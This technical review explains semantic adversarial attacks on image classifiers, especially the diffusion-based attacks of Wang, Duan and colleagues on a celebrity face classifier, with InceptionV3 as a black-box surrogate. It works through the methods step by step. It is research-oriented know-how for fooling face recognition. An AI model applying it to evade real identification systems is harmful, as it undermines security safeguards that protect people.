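# White-box and black-box semantic attacks on image classifiers: guiding generation with the target or with a surrogate such as InceptionV3

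## Adversarial images and what an attacker can see of a classifier

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as animal species, road signs or the names of known people. An adversarial attack alters a picture so that the classifier gets it wrong but a person would still get it right. Early research focused on changes too small to notice. A semantic attack drops that restriction and changes something meaningful, such as hair colour, texture or the details of a face, often using a generative model, a network that produces realistic images.

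A classifier supplies the signal that guides the generative model. In a white-box attack, this is the target, the classifier the attacker wants to fool. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the target's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and may instead use a surrogate, a different classifier that the attacker can fully access and whose outputs stand in for the target's. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks via Diffusion Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) presents white-box and black-box versions of one attack. The surrogate in the black-box version is InceptionV3, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs of everyday things.

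### From pixels to a label

The target in their main experiment is a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, which they trained on 4,263 photographs to tell 307 celebrities apart. It correctly identifies the person in about 89% of test photographs. The photographs they attacked measure 256 by 256 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each one is a list of 196,608 numbers to a computer.

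From that list the network computes 307 logits, one raw score per person. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The label is the class with the highest probability. For example, a photograph of Anna might get a logit of 6 for Anna, 5 for Beth, 3 for Carol and −2 for each of the other 304 people. Softmax converts these logits to probabilities of 66% for Anna, 24% for Beth, 3% for Carol and 7% for everyone else combined, so the label is "Anna".

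It helps an attacker to know which changes to this photograph would increase the classifier's error. A loss function measures this error as a single number, commonly $L = -\log p_{\text{true}}$, which is 0.42 here and grows as Anna's probability shrinks. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is a list of 196,608 slopes, one for each colour value. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases slightly. Backpropagation computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the network. Training uses backpropagation to adjust the parameters, while an attacker uses it to adjust the image and keeps the parameters fixed.

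The gradient has two parts, which require different access to the classifier. The first is how the loss changes with each logit. For this loss, it is $p_i$ for every wrong class and $p_i - 1$ for the right one (−0.34 for Anna, +0.24 for Beth and +0.03 for Carol). Anyone who sees the probabilities can calculate these values. The second part is how each logit changes with each colour value, which only someone with the parameters can compute directly.

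### Adversarial examples with a per-pixel limit

In the classic form of the problem the attacker may change every colour value, but none by more than a small amount $\epsilon$. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

Carlini and Wagner (2016) explain in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that the fast gradient sign method uses the gradient to determine whether to raise or lower each pixel's intensity, then shifts all pixels at once. They add that it was designed for speed, not for finding the smallest change that works. A refinement takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each.

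The best-known demonstration used a photograph of a panda and GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review of the field, reports that the label changed to "gibbon", even though the two pictures look identical.

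Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, in which a class score is a weighted sum of the inputs, to argue that such small changes can be enough. If there are $n$ inputs and the weights have average size $m$, nudging every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by $\epsilon m n$. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even when the limit on each one stays the same. For a photograph of 196,608 values, an average weight of 0.01 and a nudge of one brightness level in 255, the score moves by about 7.7, compared with Anna's lead of 1 over Beth. Random noise of the same size barely moves the score, because its pushes mostly cancel. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesize that they are linear enough, and the one-step method, which takes little compute, does work on them. With a much looser limit of 0.25 on handwritten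 digits, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

The attacks described so far are untargeted, meaning that any wrong class will do. A targeted attack aims for one chosen class. The method is nearly the same, except that the attacker computes the loss for the chosen label and takes steps that reduce it. Targeted attacks are much harder, however, because only one class counts as success, whereas an untargeted attack on the celebrity classifier can end in any of 306 wrong classes.

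### Semantic attacks

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, replaced the numerical limit with a condition on human perception. The altered image $x^*$ must change the classifier's output, $F(x^*) \neq F(x)$, while people still see the same object in it, $\Omega(x^*) = \Omega(x)$, where $\Omega$ is a function representing human vision. Nobody can compute $\Omega$, so in practice an attacker picks a kind of change that people are known to tolerate. Hosseini and Poovendran changed colours, because people identify objects mainly by shape and still recognise a blue frog as a frog.

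Their method describes each pixel by hue, saturation and brightness. It shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture by separate random amounts, leaves brightness alone, and checks whether the classifier is now wrong. If not, it draws new shifts, up to 1,000 times, allowing larger changes of saturation as it goes. On CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, this reduced the accuracy of a VGG16 network from 93.6% to 5.7%. The lower figure reflects up to 1,000 attempts per picture; a single random change of hue fooled the network on a little over 14% of pictures. A second network, trained specifically to withstand small per-pixel changes, fell from 87.3% to 8.4%, so that training evidently gave it very little protection against colour shifts. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing such images on human observers, lists this as the first unrestricted colour-based attack.

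Attribute editing goes further and alters what is in the picture. In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019) placed a face-editing network in front of a classifier that labels faces as male or female with 99.7% accuracy. One of their editors was AttGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN), meaning a generator trained in competition with a second network that is trained to distinguish its output from real photographs. AttGAN takes a face and a short list of settings for attributes such as age, glasses or hair colour, and returns the edited face. The attack keeps the input face and the editor fixed and adjusts only the settings. It passes the classifier's gradient back through the editor to calculate which direction to change each setting.

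The benefit of gradient steering depends on the generator. When Joshi and colleagues used it to adjust five attributes with AttGAN, the classifier still got 70.4% of 500 faces right. Adding a sixth attribute, eyebrows, lowered accuracy to 39.4%. They also tried ten random settings per face and kept the most damaging one, which lowered accuracy to 32.8% with five attributes and 40.4% with six. Gradient steering was therefore far less effective than random search with five attributes and barely more effective with six. With a different editor, the Fader Network, gradient steering over three attributes lowered accuracy to between 1% and 3%, while random settings left it above 80%.

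### Counting successes and judging the pictures

The usual score for an attack is its attack success rate. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, defines this as the share of adversarial images on which the classifier's answer differs from the true label. The score depends on which images are tested. The celebrity classifier already misidentifies about 11% of untouched test photographs, so an attack that changed nothing would score 11% unless someone removed those photographs first. In the 2023 diffusion attack, Wang, Duan and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the new label with the classifier's original one and counting any difference as a success. The score also depends on which classifier judges the images, because images that always fool the surrogate may rarely fool the target.

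With a per-pixel limit, a success is automatically a picture that looks almost unchanged. Semantic attacks have no such guarantee, and a method could "succeed" by wrecking the face. Authors therefore report a measure of picture quality as well, most often the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It runs two sets of images through an Inception network (a relative of the surrogate here, which will matter later), records the network's internal features for each image, and summarises each set by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of those features. The distance is

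$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

and lower means that the two sets are more alike. Zero is not a realistic goal with small sets. When Wang, Duan and colleagues compared two groups of 500 untouched celebrity photographs, they got 30.67, so figures for attacked faces need reading against that number. FID also compares sets, never individual pictures. It can show that the attacked faces as a group resemble photographs of faces, but not that a particular one still looks like Anna.

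### Turning an image into a latent and back

The 2023 attack edits faces with a diffusion model instead of a GAN. Such a model learns to undo the gradual addition of noise. In the notation of Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, the picture after $t$ steps of noising is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\, \varepsilon$$

where $x_0$ is the clean picture, $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and $\alpha_t$ shrinks from 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows. At $\alpha_t = 0.25$ the picture contributes at half strength and the noise at 0.87. By the last step, $T$, practically only noise remains.

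In training, the network receives a noisy picture and the step number and learns to predict the noise in the picture. Subtracting the predicted noise and rescaling gives an estimate of the clean picture. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, estimates the clean picture, and then mixes that estimate with less noise than before. It repeats this until no noise is left.

The original sampling procedure adds fresh random noise at every step, so one starting point can lead to many different pictures. As *Understanding DDPM Latent Codes Through Optimal Transport* (2022) puts it, no single latent space exists for a model used this way. The method of Song and colleagues, known as DDIM, leaves the random part out and works with the same trained network:

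$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\, \hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\, \varepsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

Here $\varepsilon_\theta(x_t)$ is the predicted noise and $\hat{x}_0$ is the resulting estimate of the clean image. Each step now determines the next, so the starting noise $x_T$ alone determines the final image. This makes $x_T$ a latent, an internal representation from which the model produces the image. Song and colleagues found that one latent gives much the same high-level features whether the model takes 20 steps or 1,000, and that blending two latents gives sensible in-between images. Small changes to the latent can therefore change what is in the image, as a semantic attack requires.

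An attacker who starts from a real photograph has to run the steps in reverse to find its latent. Going from $x_{t-1}$ to $x_t$ requires the noise prediction at $x_t$, which is not yet known. The standard shortcut is to use the prediction at $x_{t-1}$ instead, assuming that neighbouring steps are similar. Song and colleagues measured the resulting error by encoding and rebuilding CIFAR-10 pictures. The mean squared error, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, was 0.014 with 10 steps, 0.0023 with 50 and 0.0001 with 500. An error of 0.0023 means a typical deviation of about 12 brightness levels out of 255, whereas the panda attack changed each value by one. Passing a picture through such a model can therefore break a strict per-pixel limit before any attack begins, which is one reason diffusion-based attacks belong with the semantic ones.

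Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2026), in *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, traced most of the inversion error to the first reverse steps, closest to the clean picture, where it stays significant even with 1,000 steps. They also found that existing methods can rebuild a picture reasonably well from a latent that is not the true one. An attacker can accept an inexact latent as long as the rebuilt face looks right, but it may respond less smoothly to editing. Pictures that Zeng and colleagues generated from points between the true and estimated latents were of poor quality.

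Wang, Duan and colleagues chose DDIM because it is deterministic, so a given change in the latent has a fixed effect on the face and, through it, on the classifier's logits. Backpropagation can then compute gradients from the logits back through the face to the latent, provided that the attacker has the parameters of every network involved.

### What different attackers can see

The attacker often does not hold them. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers. They sorted the attacks by whether the attacker is assumed to be able to query the target before submitting the final image, what a query returns, how much data the attacker has, and how closely that data resembles the target's training data. Within these categories, they also distinguish whether ready-made pre-trained models exist.

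Anna's photograph shows how much the first two matter. Suppose the attacker darkens her eyebrows slightly, which lowers her logit from 6 to 5.8 and changes nothing else.

| Access to the target | Original photograph | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (white-box) | All 307 logits, and the gradient for all 196,608 colour values | The gradient already predicted the effect, as it does for any other small edit |
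| Queries returning all scores | Anna 66%, Beth 24%, Carol 3%, and 304 more | Anna 61%, Beth 27%, Carol 4%, and 304 more |
| Queries returning the top score only | Anna 66% | Anna 61% |
| Queries returning the label only | Anna | Anna |
| No queries | Nothing | Nothing |

An attacker who sees all the scores learns that the edit helped and that Beth is the closest rival. An attacker who sees only the top score still learns that the edit helped, but one who sees only the label can't detect progress until the label changes. Even the full scores give much less information than a gradient, because each query reveals the effect of only one edit. Measuring the slope for every colour value separately would take 196,609 queries, one for each value and one for the original image. Practical attacks use far fewer queries, but they still have to estimate what a white-box attacker can compute directly.

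Suya and colleagues report that, with a limit of 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack then available succeeded 20% of the time, while the best attacks with full scores almost always succeeded. Commercial services commonly return scores for only the most likely classes, yet they found only one attack designed for that case. They built a better one, but a label-only attack still mostly beat it. The additional scores should make a stronger attack possible, but only with a method that uses them well.

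A service may also charge for queries or limit their rate, and a burst of near-identical faces may look suspicious. By contrast, an attacker who owns a device that runs the target inside an encrypted enclave could query it without limit but still not see its parameters.

The word "black-box" covers every row of the table except the first. Wang, Ge and colleagues divide black-box attacks into score-based attacks, decision-based attacks (which use only the target's labels) and transfer-based attacks, which build the image on a surrogate without interacting with the target. A transfer-based attack is a pure transfer attack if it sends nothing to the target before the final image. Hosseini and Poovendran's colour-shifting method only checks whether the label has changed, so it would run as a black-box attack with up to 1,000 label queries per picture. Joshi and colleagues' attack is white-box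 because it needs the classifier's gradient. *SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) edited hair colour and facial expression with another GAN and reported 67.7% success against a commercial face-verification service without querying it. That figure and a label-only attack's success rate after 1,000 queries are both "black-box success rates", but they are not directly comparable because only the label-only attack queried the target.

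An attacker who cannot query the target has only local resources, so the data they hold matters more. Suya and colleagues grade the overlap between the attacker's data and the target's as none, partial or complete, based on both the kind of image and the set of labels. For the celebrity classifier, new photographs of the same 307 people would be complete overlap, while portraits of other people would be partial overlap because the images are similar but the names differ. The amount of data also matters, because the attacker needs it to train a surrogate. Wang, Duan and colleagues trained their target on about 14 photographs per person. An attacker who could collect as many might train a close imitation, but a handful of pictures would not be enough.

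Pre-trained models complicate this because an attacker can download one without having any data. Suya and colleagues therefore grade the data used to train the model. Most published transfer attacks fall into the easiest case, where that data overlaps completely with the target's. The 2026 benchmark of Wang, Ge and colleagues is typical, since it crafts its images on one standard ImageNet-style network and tests them on others that sort pictures into the same classes. Plentiful data with little overlap is probably the most realistic case, and the survey found no attack designed for it. Using InceptionV3 as a stand-in for the celebrity classifier is closer to this harder case, because its training pictures were mostly not portraits and none of its classes is a person's name.

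## How the target's own outputs steer a diffusion model

Wang and colleagues developed Semantic Transformation for an attacker who has the celebrity classifier's parameters. The method turns a photograph into a latent, regenerates the face, measures how far the classifier's outputs have moved, and adjusts the generation until the label changes. Their black-box attack uses the same method, but with InceptionV3 in place of the target to guide generation.

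### One face, step by step

Suppose the photograph shows Anna. The attacker runs 40 DDIM steps from the photograph towards noise and keeps the result, $x_T$, as the latent, which is as large as the photograph (196,608 numbers). The paper's text specifies DDIM in both directions, which recovers Anna's image. Its algorithm instead cites the formula that mixes a picture with random noise. Taken literally, that formula would remove nearly all of Anna's image by the last step, and the model would then generate somebody else.

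The attack then runs in a loop. In each iteration, the diffusion model generates a face from the latent in 15 steps, and the target computes its outputs for that face. A loss function combines these outputs with a measure of how different the face looks from the original. The attacker computes the gradient of this loss by backpropagation and takes a small step that lowers it.

The step can change the latent, the diffusion model's weights, or both. Changing the latent gives the same generator a different starting point. If only the weights change, the generator produces a different image from the same latent, so the attacker is in effect retraining the model on a single photograph. The attacker returns to the original weights before starting on the next one.

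After each update, the attacker checks the target's label. If it is still "Anna", the loop runs again. If it has changed, the diffusion model generates the face again in 40 steps, for better quality. The attacker checks this version too, because it differs slightly from the 15-step face and the target may still label it "Anna". The attack stops when the target mislabels the 40-step face or when a preset number of rounds runs out.

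### The two terms of the loss

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, D_{\text{LPIPS}}(x_0, \hat{x}_0) - D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x_0)\,\|\,f(\hat{x}_0)\big)$$

where $x_0$ is the original photograph, $\hat{x}_0$ the generated face, $f$ the guiding classifier (here the target) and $\lambda$ a number that sets the balance between the terms. The attacker wants the loss as low as possible.

LPIPS measures how different two pictures look. It passes both through a neural network and compares the internal features, using weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. Wang and colleagues used an LPIPS term to keep the generated face looking like the photograph. They preferred it to older formulas such as the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which miss much of what people notice.

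The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the classifier gives class $i$ the probability $p_i$ on the original and $q_i$ on the generated face, then

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The paper describes comparing logits, but the formula needs probabilities, so softmax is applied first. The loss has a minus sign, so the attack tries to make this divergence large. The idea comes from TRADES, which trains robust classifiers by using the same kind of divergence to penalise outputs that change when a picture changes slightly.

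Take a classifier with only three classes, Anna, Beth and Carol. On the original it gives them 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and on the generated face 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. The divergence is

$$0.80\ln\frac{0.80}{0.30} + 0.15\ln\frac{0.15}{0.60} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.10} \approx 0.785 - 0.208 - 0.035 \approx 0.54$$

If the LPIPS distance is 0.10 and $\lambda$ is 1, the loss is $0.10 - 0.54 = -0.44$. A perfect copy of the photograph would have a loss of 0, so the edit is better by this measure, and the label is now "Beth".

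A much cruder edit, with an LPIPS distance of 0.60, might move the outputs to 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05. The divergence then rises to 1.40 and the loss falls to −0.80. The cruder face therefore has the lower loss, even though the lighter edit had already changed the label. With $\lambda = 2$ the order reverses, with losses of −0.34 for the lighter edit and −0.20 for the cruder one. Wang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1. Since the divergence has no upper limit, minimising their loss does little by itself to keep the edit modest, and stopping at the first success helps considerably to keep the face intact.

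The loss also has no term for the label, so it rewards any change in the outputs, including a change in the wrong direction. For example, if the three probabilities became 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the divergence would be 0.32 even though the classifier would be surer of Anna than before. The separate label check prevents such a face from counting as a success.

### The path of the gradient

The gradient calculation starts at the classifier's logits. For this divergence, the slope for each logit is $q_i - p_i$, which in the three-class example is −0.50 for Anna, +0.45 for Beth and +0.05 for Carol. The most useful change therefore lowers Anna's logit and raises Beth's. Backpropagation carries these slopes through the classifier to the colour values of the generated face, where they combine with the gradient of the LPIPS term.

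The combined gradient then continues back through all 15 denoising steps to the latent:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \hat{x}_T} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \hat{x}_0}\cdot\frac{\partial \hat{x}_0}{\partial \hat{x}_{t_1}}\cdot\frac{\partial \hat{x}_{t_1}}{\partial \hat{x}_{t_2}}\cdots\frac{\partial \hat{x}_{t_{14}}}{\partial \hat{x}_T}$$

$t_1$ to $t_{14}$ mark the intermediate pictures, from the cleanest to the noisiest. If the attacker adjusts the diffusion model's weights, each of the 15 steps contributes to the gradient, because the same network performs all of them.

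This long route is the reason for using a generator. The panda attack of the previous section added the classifier's gradient directly to the pixels, which produced faint noise. A change to the latent reaches the pixels only through a model that has learned to draw faces, so it tends to appear as a different eyebrow or a shadow on the cheek. The generator constrains the changes less when the attack also alters its weights, because it can then drift from what it learned.

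If the model reproduced the photograph exactly, the attack would have no gradient to follow. The two sets of probabilities would be identical, so every slope $q_i - p_i$ would be zero, and the LPIPS distance would also be at its minimum. A face that the model rebuilds in 15 steps is never quite exact, and that small error presumably starts the search.

The route also needs a lot of memory, because backpropagation uses the intermediate results of every step. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *IDATA* that the memory existing diffusion attacks use grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Wang and colleagues used 15 steps because their graphics card could not hold more, and they expected that more steps would give smoother edits. Pan and colleagues avoid this limit by keeping two coupled copies of the latent. Each half-step changes one copy using the noise predicted from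 the other, so the attacker can undo it exactly and recompute the intermediate results instead of storing them. This takes extra computation, but the memory needed to backpropagate through the steps stays the same regardless of their number.

### Results on celebrity faces

Wang and colleagues attacked 500 photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, with the 307-person ResNet-18 as the target.

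| What the attack changes | Success rate | FID | Average rounds | Seconds per face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent only | 100% | 37.93 | 7.7 | 37.1 |
| Diffusion model's weights only | 99.2% | 36.61 | 5.0 | 30.8 |
| Both | 99.4% | 36.66 | 5.0 | 30.8 |

The gap between 99.2% and 100% is four faces out of 500, so the success rates don't distinguish the variants. The variants do differ in speed and slightly in picture quality. The conference abstract of Wang and colleagues pairs 100% success with an FID of 36.61, but those figures come from different rows of the table.

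The FID scores look good next to the 30.67 measured between two groups of untouched photographs, but the paper doesn't specify which images the attacked faces were compared with. If they were compared with a separate group of photographs, 30.67 is roughly the best possible score and the attack added about six points. If they were compared with the originals of the same faces, an attack that changed nothing would have scored 0, and 36.6 would be a substantial change. The Kernel Inception Distance, a related measure, was 0.000 between the clean groups, 0.006 for the two variants that change the weights and 0.014 for the one that changes only the latent, which suggests that adjusting only the latent reduces realism slightly more.

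For comparison, the attribute-editing attack of Joshi and colleagues was run against the same classifier and allowed to change only the age setting. It succeeded on 71.8% of faces, with an FID of 48.92. The comparison is uneven because this attack could adjust only one attribute, while the other method could adjust 196,608 latent values or a whole network.

Semantic Transformation did much worse on a task that sounds simpler, which shows that access to the target's gradient doesn't guarantee success. Against a ResNet-18 that labels faces as male or female with 98.4% accuracy, the white-box versions succeeded on only 76% to 78% of faces, took 16 to 31 rounds on average, and had FID scores between 98 and 116. Joshi and colleagues' attack, this time with six attributes to adjust, reached 85.8% with an FID of 96.3. Wang and colleagues give no reason for the drop. One likely cause is that a two-class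 task leaves only one wrong answer, while the identity task leaves 306. The classifier may also be too confident. If it gives 0.9999 to one class on the original and nearly the same on the rebuilt face, the slopes $q_i - p_i$ are close to zero and the gradient gives the attack almost no guidance.

### Why the edits stay small and local

On the identity task, Wang and colleagues observed that the white-box attack made minimal changes, concentrated in a small area of the face. They attribute this to the classifier in the divergence term. A network trained to tell people apart has its largest gradients at the features it uses to do so, and a small change to those features changes its outputs substantially.

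Two other parts of the method also favor localized changes. The LPIPS term penalizes changes elsewhere, and the attack stops at the first success, on average after five to eight rounds. No experiments vary $\lambda$ or let the attack continue past the first success, so it's hard to tell how much each part contributes. The black-box version gives the paper's explanation some support, because it keeps both of these parts but loses the focus when InceptionV3 supplies the outputs. The paper bases its observation of this focus on looking at example faces and doesn't measure the area changed.

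### Latent Masking: transplanting features from another face

The same paper has a second method, Latent Masking, which avoids the costly route back through the generator. It starts from two photographs that the target identifies correctly as different people, say Anna and a donor, Beth. The attacker encodes both into latents and replaces part of Anna's with the same part of Beth's:

$$\hat{x}_T = (1 - m)\, x_T^{\text{Anna}} + m\, x_T^{\text{Beth}}$$

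The mask $m$ is 1 where the attacker transplants and 0 elsewhere. The mask works because a diffusion latent has the same layout as the image, so a region of the latent corresponds at least roughly to a region of the image.

Latent Masking chooses where to transplant using a heatmap of the regions that most affect the target's prediction. Grad-CAM makes such a map by adding up the features in a late layer of the network, each weighted by how strongly it raises the logit of the class in question. Wang and colleagues also tried the saliency map SimpleFullGrad. Both methods need gradients inside the classifier, so Latent Masking is a white-box attack even though it never computes a gradient for the latent.

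The logits decide how much to transplant. A cut-off $\delta$ starts at 100, where the mask is empty, and falls until the label changes, with more of Beth's latent coming in as it does so. (The paper describes $\delta$ as the percentage of the map to keep, but then the search would begin with Beth's entire latent and stop at once.) Each round lowers the cut-off by

$$\max\left(\gamma\, \frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_y},\ 1\right)$$

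where $z_y$ is Anna's logit, the other term in the numerator is the highest logit among her rivals, and $\gamma$ is a constant. If Anna leads Beth by 6 to 5 and $\gamma$ is 30, the cut-off drops by 5 points. As the lead shrinks, so do the steps, down to a minimum of 1 point, which keeps the attack from transplanting much more than it needs.

Latent Masking succeeded on 98.8% to 99.8% of the identity photographs in 19 to 27 seconds each, somewhat faster than Semantic Transformation, but its FID was much worse, at 64 to 67. The method does not penalise visible changes, and its edits extend beyond the mask because the diffusion model redraws the whole face from the combined latent. Making the mask from Anna's heatmap, Beth's or the sum of the two made little difference. The paper's explanation is that the features that identify a person are in similar places in most portraits.

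A harder problem with counting these as successes is that the method puts another person's features in exactly the regions the classifier uses to identify a person. With enough of Beth's eyes and nose in the picture, "not Anna" may be the right answer, and the study did not test whether people still saw Anna. *AdvDiffuser* (2023), another diffusion attack, uses heatmaps in the opposite way. It preserves the salient regions and perturbs the less important ones, which makes it easier to argue that the subject of the picture has stayed the same.

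### AdvDiff: a nudge at every denoising step

Semantic Transformation generates a complete face before it computes any gradient, but an attacker can also intervene during generation. *AdvDiff* (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2023) adds the target's gradient at each denoising step without changing the diffusion model's weights.

Their attack needs no photograph. It starts from random noise and a class for the model to draw, such as "mushroom". At every step the model predicts the noise twice, with and without the class name, and exaggerates the difference so that the picture moves towards a mushroom. This is classifier-free guidance, a standard technique in image generation. After each step, AdvDiff adds a push towards a chosen wrong label $y_a$:

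$$x_{\text{new}} = x + s\,\sigma_t^2\, g, \qquad g = \nabla_x \ln p_{\text{target}}(y_a \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the partly denoised image after the step, $p_{\text{target}}$ is the probability the target assigns to the wrong label, $s$ sets the strength of the guidance, and $\sigma_t$ is the amount of noise added in that step.

The factor $\sigma_t^2$ comes from Bayes' theorem. The model draws the next picture from a bell curve with centre $\mu$ and spread $\sigma_t$. To draw pictures that the target also labels $y_a$, the attacker multiplies that curve by the target's probability for $y_a$. If the logarithm of that probability is close to a straight line with slope $g$ near the centre, the product is another bell curve with the same spread, centred at $\mu + \sigma_t^2 g$. Deterministic DDIM adds no fresh randomness, so $\sigma_t$ is zero and this shift would vanish. Dai and colleagues instead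 subtract $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$ times the gradient of the log-probability from the predicted noise.

This scheme avoids the memory problem because it doesn't backpropagate the gradient through the chain of denoising steps. The drawback is that the target has to classify unfinished images. It was trained on clean photographs and can't classify images that are mostly noise, so Dai and colleagues found the guidance ineffective in the early steps. They suggest training a separate classifier to provide the guidance, but then the guidance would no longer come from the target.

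AdvDiff partly makes up for this with a second technique. Once the picture is complete, it computes the target's gradient on the clean result, adds a scaled copy to the starting noise, and generates again, for five rounds on ImageNet. More rounds raised the success rate but lowered the picture quality, because they disturb the statistics of the starting noise. This fits Dai and colleagues' argument against earlier GAN attacks, that a generator has learned to work from ordinary random noise and a latent pushed along a gradient may no longer resemble it. The same problem could in principle affect Semantic Transformation's edited latents, although Dai and colleagues did not test that method.

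Against a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, AdvDiff succeeded 99.8% of the time and took 9.2 seconds per image. Its images had an FID of 16.2, compared with 12.3 for the same diffusion model without an attack. A version that only pushed away from the true label, as the divergence term in Semantic Transformation does, succeeded almost as often (99.5%) but had a worse FID of 22.8. Choosing a wrong label guides generation towards a class the diffusion model has learned, whereas pushing away from the true label doesn't specify one. These scores are not comparable with those for celebrity faces, because the images, reference sets and targets differ.

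When an attack doesn't start from a photograph, its success depends on the image showing the class the attacker requested. Sometimes the guidance is too strong and the diffusion model draws a different class, so the classifier is right. Dai and colleagues had 20 people look for such cases among generated handwritten digits. The reviewers flagged 102 of 1,000 digits from AdvDiff and 425 of 1,000 from an older GAN attack. About a tenth of AdvDiff's digits may therefore not have been adversarial.

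*Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (Zhang, Zhang and Wischik, 2024) also uses the target classifier's gradient at each step, but addresses both weaknesses. At every step, the method estimates the finished picture and gives the classifier that estimate instead of the noisy version. It also fine-tunes the diffusion model on the one photograph under attack so that its outputs stay close to that photograph, which requires a separate round of training for every image. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) groups this method and AdvDiff with the white-box attacks because both use the target classifier's gradient.

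Zhang and colleagues also measured how the strength of the guidance affects whether people notice the changes. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs at three strengths, then showed annotators each original beside its altered version and asked which one a computer had modified. If the two were indistinguishable, annotators would choose wrongly half the time. At the weakest setting, the attack fooled ResNet-50 on 84.5% of images and the annotators on 31.2%. At the strongest, it fooled ResNet-50 on 91.3% and the annotators on 25.4%.

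## What changes when InceptionV3 takes the target's place

An attacker without the celebrity classifier's parameters can't compute its gradient. In the black-box version of Semantic Transformation, Wang and colleagues therefore calculate the divergence term from InceptionV3's outputs and leave the rest of the loss unchanged. The gradient still runs back through the denoising steps but starts at InceptionV3's logits.

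An ordinary classification loss can't be used when InceptionV3 replaces the target. Computing $-\log p_{\text{true}}$ requires the surrogate's probability for the correct class, and InceptionV3 has no output for Anna or for any of the other 306 people. The divergence only compares one classifier's outputs on two pictures, so it needs no correct label and works with any classifier, whatever its classes. However, it can reward a change in InceptionV3's output without indicating which change would switch the target's prediction from "Anna" to someone else.

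### How InceptionV3 responds to a portrait

InceptionV3 sorts pictures into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet challenge. According to *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang, Yau and colleagues, 2021), only three of these classes describe people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Yang and colleagues still found at least one face in 17% of all images and in 59% of those from clothing classes. But when they blurred or covered every face and trained a range of standard networks on the result, accuracy fell by at most 1%.

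A network trained on ImageNet classes divides its probability among them even when the input is a portrait. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) ran InceptionV3 on portraits from FFHQ, a large collection of face photographs, and on generated faces that imitate them. The top label was typically an accessory, such as "bow tie", "seat belt" or "mortarboard". They also mapped which parts of a generated portrait most influence FID, which is computed from the layer just before InceptionV3's logits. On average, these parts lay outside the face, and in individual pictures they matched the area where an object with the top label would be.

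Face-recognition networks rely on different parts of the picture. *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* (2025) reports that in one such network, 48% to 60% of the active area lay on the face, depending on the threshold, and less than 2% on clothes. The celebrity ResNet-18 also learned to tell people apart, so its pattern is probably similar.

InceptionV3's internal features may still be useful for faces. Yang and colleagues found that networks trained on blurred faces, then trained further to recognise facial attributes in celebrity photographs, did about as well as networks first trained on the original pictures. Features such as edges and textures presumably serve for faces too. However, the extra training in that experiment taught each network which features mattered, whereas Wang and colleagues use InceptionV3 without further training.

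### A large change in the wrong output

Suppose InceptionV3 gives Anna's photograph a probability of 0.60 for "bow tie", 0.10 for "seat belt" and 0.30 for all other classes together. One possible edit turns the knot at her collar into a diagonal strap. This swaps the first two probabilities and leaves the others alone, so the divergence is

$$0.60\ln\frac{0.60}{0.10} + 0.10\ln\frac{0.10}{0.60} \approx 1.08 - 0.18 = 0.90$$

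With an LPIPS distance of 0.10 and $\lambda = 1$, the loss is −0.80. That is better than the −0.44 of the earlier white-box example, in which the label changed from "Anna" to "Beth". But Anna's face is unchanged here, so the target would presumably still label it "Anna".

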